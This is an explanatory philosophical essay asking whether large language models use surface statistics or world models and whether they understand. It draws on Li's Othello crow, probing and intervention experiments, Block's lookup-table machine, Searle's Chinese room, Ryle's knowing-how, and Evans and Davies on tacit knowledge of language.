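# Surface statistics, world models and understanding in large language models

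## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next, and by repeating this step it produces essays, computer code and answers to questions. Some models handle grammar, chess and geography reliably, even though nobody writes the rules or facts of these subjects into them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to explain this. Some attribute it to statistics about which words follow which, while others think the program has a model of the world that the words describe, and with it some degree of understanding.

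Kenneth Li, a computer scientist at Harvard, used a crow as a simple stand-in for such a system in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). Two friends play Othello, a board game with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid, next to an open window. They say only the names of their moves, such as E3, D3 and C4. The crow sits outside, where it cannot see the board. After many visits, it starts calling out moves of its own, and almost every one is legal in the current position.

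Suppose one of the friends says that the crow understands Othello. The friend adds nothing to the record of the crow's legal moves, but might be predicting that the crow will stay right in unusual positions, guessing how it produces its moves, or giving it a kind of credit that people give to players but not to parrots. A person could accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Predicting the next token

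Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, state the training goal as learning, for each position *i* in a text, the probability

P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁),

which is the chance of each candidate given everything before it. Training adjusts the numerical weights on a network's connections so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual token. After "To be or not to", a network that gave "be" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 incurs 2.30. Developers repeat this over as much as trillions of words, then train the result further to hold a conversation; frontier models also go through reinforcement learning, which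 rewards successful outputs.

An n-gram model is a much older way to reach the same goal without a neural network. It counts which words followed the last few words in a collection of text. If the collection contains "the best pet is a" 100 times, followed by "dog" 60 times, "cat" 30 times and "goldfish" 10 times, the model gives "dog" a probability of 60/100, or 0.6. Given "My landlord is allergic to fur, so the best pet is a", a model with a five-word window still gives "dog" 0.6, because "fur" lies outside the window. With a window wide enough to include the landlord's allergy, the exact string probably never occurs in the collection, so there are no counts to divide. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ strings of five words and 10⁴⁰ strings of ten, far more than any library contains. Going back to a shorter window would exclude "fur" again.

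The table holds surface statistics in the strict sense: regularities in which symbols follow which, usable without representing what produced them. Nothing in it stands for pets or landlords. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), the source of the pet example, describes a "deflationary" view that language models do what the table does, but at an unprecedented scale. Taken literally, this view conflicts with the arithmetic above once a model handles long sentences that nobody has written before. Its defenders can retreat to a broader version, in which the model has learned a great many heuristics, which are simple, narrow rules that are often right in the cases they cover.

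The training goal does not settle the matter, because the penalty depends only on the output probabilities, and very different procedures can produce the same ones. For example, in choosing between "is" and "are", one procedure matches the verb to the nearest noun, and another matches it to the subject. Both continue "The keys" with "are", but they differ after "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular. If the training text held only sentences like the first, the two procedures would receive the same penalty. Researchers have tested something similar. Millière and Buckner report that networks trained only on text in which subjects were next to their verbs still chose the right verb when many words separated the two.

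Developers train language models to predict tokens, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all the models do. Millière and Buckner call that inference the "redescription fallacy". The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) puts the point more bluntly in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a human is a predictor of the next sense-datum, and that at the levels where the human is something more, so is the AI. The second claim does not follow from the first. Exposing the fallacy removes an argument against rich internal structure, but it is not evidence that the structure exists. The conditions of training also still matter, since mathematicians can prove limits on what a given network design can compute, whatever the data.

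### Parrots and projections

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of the sceptical view. "Stochastic" means governed by probabilities. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to information about how those forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". Its reasoning starts from the idea that a language pairs forms with meanings, while training text supplies only the forms. People who talk to each other have intentions and keep track of each other's beliefs. On this view, readers bring those habits to a machine's output and find coherence they supplied themselves.

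Bender and colleagues deny that a language model's output is based on communicative intent, "any model of the world", or a model of the reader's mind. Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This supports the denial of communicative intent, but it gives much less support to the denial of a world model, since the crow has never shared thoughts with anyone either and might still be keeping track of the board.

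In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) still describes large language models as modelling the distribution of word forms and repeatedly outputting likely next words. She suggests that their "reasoning" may be only an interpretation by the people testing them. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she described correct output as "just by chance". This remark is more defensible if it means that accuracy is a by-product of a process that is not aimed at truth. If it means that correct output is luck, it cannot be right for a predictor that succeeds nearly every time.

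Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, took the opposite view in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He first denied that this was statistics, then corrected himself, saying "it is statistics but what is statistics?" He argued that to compress the regularities of human writing into a limited space, a system has to capture whatever produces them, which is people with thoughts, feelings and ideas. The landlord example shows why this argument is attractive. Any number of sentences could mention an allergy before asking about pets, and a compact record of which animals have fur would serve for all of them, whereas a table would need an entry for each.

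Still, the argument is weak where it relies on "well", because a large enough collection of heuristics might predict very well while capturing only fragments of what lies behind the text. Experiments have to determine whether training produces such a collection or the compact record. The argument also uses "understand" without justifying it, since the need to compress would show at most that the system represents the source of its data.

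In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a 2022 survey that asked researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Their answers split almost evenly.

Li's 2023 essay presents world models and surface statistics as alternatives in its title. A reader commenting on Mitchell's post objected that a list of Othello moves determines the position on the board, so any fact about the board is also a statistical fact about the moves. That is correct, so the contrast has to concern what a system builds from the information and does with it, not whether the information is statistical. One system may also do both. Beckmann and Queloz expect a single model to contain mechanisms of many grades, from verbatim memory upwards, and recommend asking which of them carries out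 a particular task.

### What counts as a world model

Mitchell, a computer scientist, links human understanding to having "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", models that also capture causes and yield predictions. She illustrates this with four examples from Jacob Andreas of MIT. A lookup table of facts about the solar system gives only the answers stored in it. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows tomorrow's position but not what would happen if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A gravitational simulator can show that too. Only the simulator fully meets Mitchell's description, and when she wrote, she saw little evidence of anything so detailed in language models.

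Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, ask for less in one way and more in another. Write *w* for a condition of the world, α for the process that turns it into input for the network, and *f*₁ for the part of the network that turns input into internal activity. The activity contains a world model if there is a simple function *g* such that

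*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*),

where φ is some simple description of the world. For the crow, φ(*w*) might be the colour of the disc on square E6, which a person finds by looking at the board. The equation holds if reading *g* off the crow's internal activity gives the same colour. Both functions have to be simple, because a complicated *g* could work out the position by itself and the crow would deserve none of the credit.

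Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract the same facts directly from the input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough layout of facts about countries and capitals, so finding that layout inside a network that received such counts would prove nothing about the network. A world model is "emergent" only if the output does not already contain it, as it would if the network's task were to report the colour of E6. Li and colleagues also do not attribute a world model to a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly from a stored list of move sequences.

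Their definition does not, however, require the ability to simulate what happens next. A crow that kept an exact record of the current position, but could do nothing else with it, would have a world model by their definition but not by Mitchell's. Conversely, a working causal simulator would meet Mitchell's definition but not satisfy their equation if it were so scrambled across a network's activity that no simple function could read it.

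A usable middle course is to define a world model as an internal structure that represents the states of a domain and how they change, and that the system uses to produce its outputs. A state is the set of facts at one moment that determine what can happen next, such as a board position or a location on a map. This definition includes change, which Li and colleagues leave out, without requiring the deep causal laws that Mitchell wants.

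### Probes and interventions

In Li's story, the friends eventually discover that the crow keeps track of the game with a grid of two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill. The seeds are arranged like the game in progress, and the crow nudges one more seed after each call. One friend distracts the crow and rearranges some seeds. The crow looks back and calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position. Finding the seeds corresponds to a probe, and moving them corresponds to an intervention.

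A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact off a network's internal activity. Suppose a toy network's activity at some layer consists of four numbers. Researchers feed it sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and the first number comes out near +1 for plural subjects and near −1 for singular ones. Their probe is then the rule that a positive first number means a plural subject. If the rule also works on sentences they held back, the activity carries that information. Real networks have thousands of these numbers, and the probe is usually a weighted sum of them. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to one property or thing.

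But suppose the later layers of the toy network take their input only from the third and fourth numbers. The probe still succeeds, but the first number has no influence on the verb. Li and colleagues make this point more generally, and add that with enough dimensions it is not surprising if some weighted sum matches a simple fact that the network never uses. A probe can also detect the wrong property. Millière and Buckner describe probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true but did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. Running the same probe on an untrained network is a useful check against overly favorable results, but it cannot show that the trained network uses the information the probe finds.

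Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by intervening, which means changing the network's internal activity and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. In the toy network, they would change the first number from +1 to −1 during "The keys to the cabinet" and leave the rest alone. If the network now continues with "is", it was relying on that number. In a real experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural damaged a model's choice of verbs. Flipping a value gives better evidence than erasing it, because many kinds of damage could spoil agreement but only a few would produce the specific mistake the researchers predicted.

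Li and colleagues use a case from 2017, when researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The unit controls the tone but does not determine which character comes next, so it is at best a small part of what the network uses to make its predictions.

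### Three questions about the crow

The crow could have a rival that has no seeds, has memorised a huge number of games, and is right as often as the crow.

Whether they differ inside is a question about mechanism. We can answer it for the crows by looking at the windowsill, and for networks by using probes and interventions, with the reservations above.

The difference often shows in behaviour. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, and a program that played the video game Breakout well but failed when researchers moved its paddle by a few pixels. Such systems lack robust competence, which is success that persists when the task or the conditions differ from those already met. Even Sutskever, speaking to Patel again in November 2025, suggested that poor generalization might help explain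 why models did better on tests than in real work. Yet behaviour is an uncertain guide in both directions. Millière and Buckner warn that a system can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A system can also succeed without that ability, since a large enough stock of games would carry the second crow through every position the friends ever tried.

Whether a system with a world model also understands is a further question. Li shows that his crow consults a model of the board but expressly declines to say whether it understands what it hears. Li and colleagues prefer to ask only about world models, because they think the question of understanding causes misunderstandings. Beckmann and Queloz argue instead that the internal findings do bear on understanding, given a theory of what understanding is, and their own theory begins from the grasp of connections. The same findings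 can support the opposite conclusion under a different theory. Someone who holds, with Bender and colleagues, that meaning depends on communicative intent may agree that the crow has a model of the game and still deny that it understands what it hears.

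## Conversation by lookup table and by rule book

The crow that memorised its games has a well-known counterpart in conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject by looking up every reply. A year earlier John Searle, also an American philosopher, had described a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. The two cases support different conclusions, though people often cite them together against language models. Only Block's conclusion is compatible with a world model making a difference.

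### A reply for every conversation

Block was attacking the idea that intelligence consists in what a system can do. The best-known version is Alan Turing's test of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. If passing the test defines intelligence, then intelligence depends on how gullible the judges are. Block's example is ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by searching for key words. Any sentence containing "father" might get the response "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

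So Block improved the definition before attacking it. He defined intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". Intelligence here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. The word "capacity" lets people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid count as intelligent, and "whatever they may be" means the definition doesn't depend on a judge thinking of good questions.

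The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large enough team could in principle go through them all and keep the ones that read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. To keep the character consistent, they might write that party's lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would have said them. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with A, B, C. In a tidier version, the programmers build a tree with one reply for each possible remark and a new branch for everything the judge could type next.

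Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He argues that such a machine could exist and could reply sensibly to anything, yet would have no intelligence, so the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. Since the replies lack nothing, intelligence must depend on how they are produced. Block calls this doctrine psychologism.

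### Could it exist, and is it really stupid?

Block himself raises the objection that the table could not be built. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a coherent description of a counterexample is enough for that. This seems right against a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't answer someone who treats good conversation only as evidence of intelligence. That person can reply that, because the table cannot be built, an hour of sensible talk still shows that something better than a table is producing it.

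Block illustrates the machine's stupidity by comparing it to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the game against the other. We already accept that we can't judge Jones's intelligence from this performance, so Block thinks he is applying our ordinary concept of intelligence rather than a new one.

Block says in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary. The comparison could mislead by suggesting that the fault is that its words came from other people, as a language model's training text also did. If a cosmic accident had produced the same machine, with no programmers, it would be just as unintelligent. And a machine whose designers gave it general methods of learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own, much as children do although their parents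 brought them up.

One critique, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the last step, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows its lack of intelligence. One way to develop this argument is to look for something the machine could not do, such as telling the time, since its programmers wrote every reply in advance. Block can respond by enlarging the table. He argues that a being's senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a finite time, so the programmers could in principle list every possible stream of sights and sounds, including clock faces, and store a response to each.

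The machine can still only handle conversations up to a fixed length. To extend the hour to two, the programmers would have to start again, whereas a person can just keep talking. Block concedes that people probably have an unlimited capacity under some idealisation, with endless memory and no boredom or death. But to state that idealisation, his opponent has to distinguish memory from language processing and motivation, and so has to refer to what goes on inside. The same problem affects an amendment that Block credits to Daniel Dennett, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. This is a condition on the processing, so anyone who adopts it accepts Block's claim that intelligence depends on how the responses are produced.

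Block's argument is weak on what intelligence does require. He says that his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, but admits that he wishes he could say more about what richness is. He does not require a system to work as we do, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology worked on quite different principles. His argument rules out one way of producing behaviour, and the others have to be judged case by case.

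### The size of the table

The arithmetic for a language model is easy to do. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a passage of 100 tokens, which is about a paragraph of English. The number of possible passages is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

A network with ten trillion weights can store only 10¹³ numbers. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if each atom recorded one passage, the universe would hold one in every 10³⁹⁰ passages.

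Nearly all of these passages are gibberish, but leaving them out would not help much, because the judge is free to type gibberish and the machine must still respond sensibly. The tree is smaller, since it needs branches only for the judge's tokens. If the judge types 50 of the 100 tokens, roughly half a paragraph, the tree needs about 50,000⁵⁰, or 10²³⁵, branches. Even if the judge had to stick to ordinary English, with only ten plausible choices at each token, the tree would need 10⁵⁰ branches, about the number of atoms in the Earth.

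So no real model is such a table. Millière and Buckner reach the same conclusion from experiments, which show that language models memorise some training passages word for word but can memorise only a limited amount, and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Yet a model with a vocabulary of this size assigns probabilities to the next token after any of the 10⁴⁷⁰ passages. It must therefore use the same weights for vast numbers of different inputs and work out its response from parts that those inputs share.

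The calculation rules out a lookup table but doesn't show which of the remaining mechanisms a model uses. ELIZA, a program of 200 lines, also had a response to everything. Novelty doesn't prove much either. A thousand simple rules, each of which either applies to a passage or doesn't, can combine in up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) ways, so a system built entirely from shallow rules could keep producing new sentences indefinitely.

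Block noted that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, and he thought a machine that only had to match them might get by with a fairly small number of trees plus some of ELIZA's tricks. The broader version of the deflationary view of language models is close to this. Beckmann and Queloz describe it as treating the models as real-world approximations of "Blockhead", philosophers' nickname for Block's machine.

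Millière and Buckner state the more careful version of this scepticism in terms of interpolation, which means handling cases that sufficiently resemble the training examples. On this view, models can produce new text but will fail where the training data offer little or no support. Sceptics can point to cases where small changes in the wording of a task make performance collapse. The interpolation theory is much better than the lookup-table theory, partly because experiments could refute it.

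In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein try to refute the challenge that language models memorise a great deal and extend it with shallow shortcuts, though they don't mention Block or Searle. Their evidence comes from small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic and on Othello, which succeeded on cases that the researchers had kept out of training. They conclude that language models "do not simply use shallow heuristics". This inference from small networks to large ones is too quick, because the experiments show that training *can* produce a general method, but not that a large model used one for any particular answer.

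They also observe that memorisation is a threat only on some theories of representation. If a state represents whatever it carries information about, a system that has memorised everything can still represent the world. Block's machine shows how weak that condition is. Each place in his tree corresponds to exactly one conversation so far, so the machine's current place carries complete information about everything that either party has typed, yet it would be strange to conclude that the machine has a good grasp of the discussion. Requiring that a *simple* function be able to read the facts off the system's internal activity helps to exclude the machine, because its place in the tree might be no more than a 235-digit address. To find out from the address whether the judge had mentioned an allergy, one would have to look up the conversation and read it.

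### The man in the room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), Searle imagines a conversation produced by rules rather than a lookup table. He is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and might not even recognize the writing as Chinese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with rules for which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. The story might be about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying, and one of the questions might be whether he ate it. With good enough rules, Searle's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands nothing of the story.

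These rules are fully explicit, since the man reads and understands them and could recite them, but they identify the Chinese symbols only by shape. Searle claims that a computer running a program is in the same position. A program operates on symbols according to their form, whereas thoughts are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality. Searle argues that operating on forms is never enough to produce this property. In his view, the causal powers of the brain produce it in people and animals. He accepts that machines could think, since he regards the brain as a machine, but denies that running the right program would be enough to make one think.

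Searle argues against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he contrasts this with weak AI, the view that computers only simulate thought, as they simulate the weather.

Searle's thought experiment largely carries over to a language model, even though the model contains no rule book for Chinese, because a person could in principle do the network's arithmetic by hand. If a model uses all of its trillion weights, each token takes about two trillion multiplications and additions. At one a second, the man in Searle's room would need more than 60,000 years per token. If anything, he would know less than in Searle's version, because he would see only numbers.

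### The systems reply and the robot reply

The usual first response to Searle is that the man is only a component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle adds that if processing information were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand too, since we can describe digestion as a kind of information processing.

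I think the memorising version proves less than Searle supposes, or at least that the step from the man to the system needs an argument he doesn't give. The man answers correctly when asked in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, but has no idea when asked in English. We would see this if there were no understanding of Chinese in him, and also if there were some that his English-speaking self couldn't access. The story describes how things seem to the man, and defenders of the systems reply denied from the start that this settles the matter. But the reply doesn't explain why the whole system should understand. A defender can avoid attributing understanding to stomachs by saying that only systems with the right organisation understand, and would then have to say which organisation that is.

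Block reports the philosopher William Lycan's warning that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, the molecules bouncing around you would not look like part of anybody's experience. Lycan was criticising an earlier example of Block's, in which an army of people operates a robot. Block replied with a version that has one operator, so that nobody could object that the number of people hid the system as a whole. Searle's room also has one operator, but Lycan's example still gives a reason to distrust the view from inside a system.

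Defenders of the robot reply concede that shuffling symbols in a sealed room is not enough for understanding. They propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols have causal connections to objects such as hamburgers. Searle points out that they are giving up the claim that the program alone is sufficient. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before.

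Engineers have since built such systems. Goldstein and Levinstein call the complaint that language models have no senses "fragile", because many models now accept images and some control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, could pick out a bag of crisps on a counter and fetch it. This is a good answer to people who object only to training on text, but it doesn't answer Searle, because the picture of the crisps reaches the network as numbers, and the man could process those too.

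Goldstein and Levinstein have another answer, which applies even to models trained only on text. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes certain activity in a network, so a causal chain runs from the animals to the activity. One thing can also represent another because they share a cause. A low barometer reading represents a storm, although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Both points count against the claim that a system which receives only text can never connect its symbols to anything but other symbols, a claim that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated with an octopus eavesdropping on an undersea cable. But Goldstein and Levinstein are asking whether internal states are about anything, under theories that explain this by causes, information and similar relations. Searle would say that the man in the robot has all those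 connections and still lacks understanding.

The philosopher Emma Borg separates meaning from understanding in a 2025 article on Turing tests and Chinese rooms. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, she holds that a model's words have meaning because they inherit their links to the world from the community whose language they belong to, but that the model lacks the "original intentionality" needed for conscious understanding. This fits the Chinese room rather well, since the notes the man passes out are meaningful to any Chinese reader even though he doesn't understand them.

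### What a world model would change

Suppose the symbols the man receives are Othello moves in a script he can't read. Following his rule book, he keeps 64 trays on the floor, puts a black or white counter in one of them whenever a symbol arrives, turns over certain other counters, and checks the trays before he hands a symbol back. The trays track the state of the board, as the birdseed did for the crow, so they are a world model by the definition adopted earlier, even though the man may not know that he is playing a game.

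Block's objection to his own machine does not apply to this room, which works out each move from a compact set of rules and a record of the board, and so can handle games that nobody has listed. The room may still not be intelligent, but Block's reason for denying that it is no longer holds. Searle's objection still applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and especially the version that treats minds as information-processing systems. Rearranging the information processing therefore cannot answer his objection. One of Searle's critics proposed a program that copies the brain of a Chinese speaker neuron by neuron. Searle replied by imagining the man opening and closing valves on a system of water pipes laid out like the brain, and insisted that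 neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese.

So if Searle is right, finding a world model inside a language model is no evidence that it understands, however careful the probes and interventions. Such findings are relevant if Block is right and Searle is wrong. Block rejected Searle's general conclusion. He held that some systems in which a person moves the symbols around are intelligent, and that others lack intelligence because the causal relations among their states do not match those among ours.

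Even Block does not think rich processing is always enough. He imagines a robot double of you, controlled by a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the tiny person works out from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it. This process is nothing like a lookup table, and the manual may be an excellent model of you. Block suspects that the double simulates your thoughts without having any, though he admits that his argument for this is incomplete. A network that predicts what human writers will write next may be more like the double than the lookup table. If so, it could contain a very good model of people who understand Othello, but it would still be unclear whether the network itself understands Othello.

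## Speaking grammatically without knowing the rules

Most English speakers know the language without being able to state many of its rules, whereas the man in Searle's room can recite every rule he follows but knows no Chinese. English speakers end "liked" with a *t* sound, "loved" with a *d* sound and "hated" with an extra syllable, and they choose correctly even for verbs they have never heard. Few could say that the choice depends on the verb's last sound. The ending is an extra syllable after *t* or *d*, a *t* after other sounds that don't use the vocal cords, such as *k* and *p*, and a *d* after all other sounds.

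The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small network that learned the past-tense endings of English verbs. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) contrasts rules like the one for these endings with "i before e except after c", which people can repeat. It also gives a reason to be careful about the word "know". A rule can describe the pattern of a honeycomb, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other. Nothing in the hive states the rule, and nobody thinks the wax knows geometry. If speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar, meaning knowledge that shapes what they say although they cannot state it, something has to distinguish them from the wax.

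### Knowing how and knowing that

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, rejected the assumption that people act intelligently only by first thinking of a truth or a rule and then applying it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, recites them on request and still plays badly, because he doesn't notice which maxim fits the position or can't see how to apply it. He knows *that* many things are true of chess without knowing *how* to play it well.

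Ryle supports the distinction with a regress argument. Suppose that acting intelligently always required considering a rule first. People can also consider rules well or badly. A chess player who thinks about controlling the centre while his king is under attack has chosen his rule stupidly. To choose it intelligently, he would first have to consider a rule for choosing rules, and before that a rule for choosing among those, and so on without end, so he could never make a move.

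A second version, which Ryle takes from Lewis Carroll, concerns a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher gives him an extra premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts it but still doesn't see, and another premise of the same kind doesn't help. In Ryle's view, knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference, which a person can do without ever having heard the rule.

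Ryle thinks we follow the rules of grammar without thinking of them, as a good chess player follows tactical principles. He rejects the reply that speakers acknowledge the rules "implicitly", since a fool could also acknowledge them implicitly and still misapply them.

The regress argument is weaker against a stored rule that a mechanism simply carries out. A pocket calculator doesn't have to select its instructions intelligently, so no regress starts. A linguist could agree with Ryle about chess and still hold that the brain contains rules of grammar, written in a code that only its language system can use. Rumelhart and McClelland call this the "explicit inaccessible rule" view. Ryle would deny that hidden formulas could make speech intelligent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends him by arguing that opponents who start from mental representations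 beg the question. But the regress argument does not settle whether the brain contains such formulas.

In *Knowing How* (2001), the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenge the distinction, arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* illustrates their analysis with Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle. There is some way of riding that she knows to be a way for her to ride, and she knows this under a "practical mode of presentation". Roughly, she grasps it as a rider does, whereas Sue, who has only read books about cycling, does not.

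As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, they answer the regress by limiting its first step to the claim that people use knowledge-how when they act intentionally, rather than in everything they do. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses it, unlike a clumsy person who trips. Bringing a fact to mind need not be intentional either. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without first deciding to consider it, so she needs no further know-how to consider it.

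This is a good reply to the version of the regress in which the agent deliberately consults a rule, but the analysis has another problem. A swimming instructor might point to someone in the pool and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson can reply that he lacks the practical mode of presentation, but critics object that this phrase only renames know-how. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already execute, so that someone who represents swimming in this way can swim.

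For grammar, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because neither requires speakers to state the rules or consult them. Waights Hickman, in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, accepts both that knowing a language is knowing how to do something and that it is knowledge of propositions. She points out that a piano teacher with arthritis still knows how to play, so knowing how to do something can't simply be the ability to do it. Her main opponent, Michael Devitt, objects that the rules of a language are distinct from the processes in a speaker's head, and that linguists aren't entitled to assume the two match. Several sets of rules can fit the same sentences, so we need evidence beyond the sentences a speaker gets right before we can credit her with one particular set.

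### A language of one hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans described in 1981 what such evidence would be. His example is a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so *Fa* means "John is bald" and *Gb* means "Harry is happy".

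One speaker has learned the language's 100 sentences as a list, with a separate disposition for each. Another has twenty dispositions, one for each word, and a way of combining them. Both can correctly say what any of the 100 sentences means, so no test on the present language could tell them apart.

The two speakers begin to behave differently when the language changes. Suppose a teacher introduces a new name, *k*, by telling both speakers that *Fk* means that Kate is bald. The other speaker can now also understand *Gk* and the eight remaining sentences about Kate, but the list speaker needs nine more lessons to learn them. With a thousand names and a thousand predicates, the list would have a million entries, while the other speaker would need 2,000 words and the same way of combining them.

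The two speakers also forget differently. If the second speaker forgets what *a* stands for, she loses all ten sentences about John together. The list speaker can forget *Fa* and keep *Ga*. If she forgot ten sentences at random, the chance that they all shared a word would be about one in 870 billion.

A sceptic might say that the list speaker also has a disposition for the word *a*, since she takes every sentence containing it to be about John. Evans has to exclude this to keep his distinction. He uses "disposition" to mean a real state of the speaker that causes the behaviour, so a speaker has a disposition for *a* only if a single state causes her to take all ten sentences to be about John. As Wright (1986) puts it in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, the right theory of what speakers know then depends on the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain,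 that make up their dispositions.

### One cause for many sentences

Another philosopher, Martin Davies, turned this into a general requirement. If a theory of a language uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, a speaker who tacitly knows the theory must have one state that helps to cause her understanding of all of them. Philosophers call this the mirror constraint, because the causes in the speaker have to mirror the derivations in the theory. The axiom that *a* stands for John appears in ten derivations, so someone who tacitly knows it has a common cause for her understanding of ten sentences, though she doesn't need to have the axiom written anywhere in her head.

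Davies also considered a theory with no separate principle of combination. Each predicate has its own instructions, so under the axiom for *F*, combining *F* with any name makes a sentence that is true if the thing named is bald. This theory has twenty axioms, and its rival has twenty-one. In the subtitle of his 1987 paper, Davies asked whether a 5% difference can matter. He argued that it can, because the two kinds of speaker would revise their understanding differently. If evidence persuaded a speaker that she had misunderstood how names and predicates combine, she could put all 100 sentences right with a single correction if she used the separate principle, but would have to correct ten predicates if she didn't.

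Patterns of loss can mislead, as Davies showed with a case described in the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020). A list speaker's 100 entries sit in a grid of memory cells. The cells need two kinds of nutrient, and each supply feeds one row or one column. When a supply fails, the speaker loses ten sentences that share a word, exactly as she would if she had forgotten the word. She still has only a list, though, because the supply sustains the entries without containing any information about what they mean. Davies therefore also looks at how speakers revise what they know. If this speaker were persuaded that *F* means "is tall", she would have no single entry to correct.

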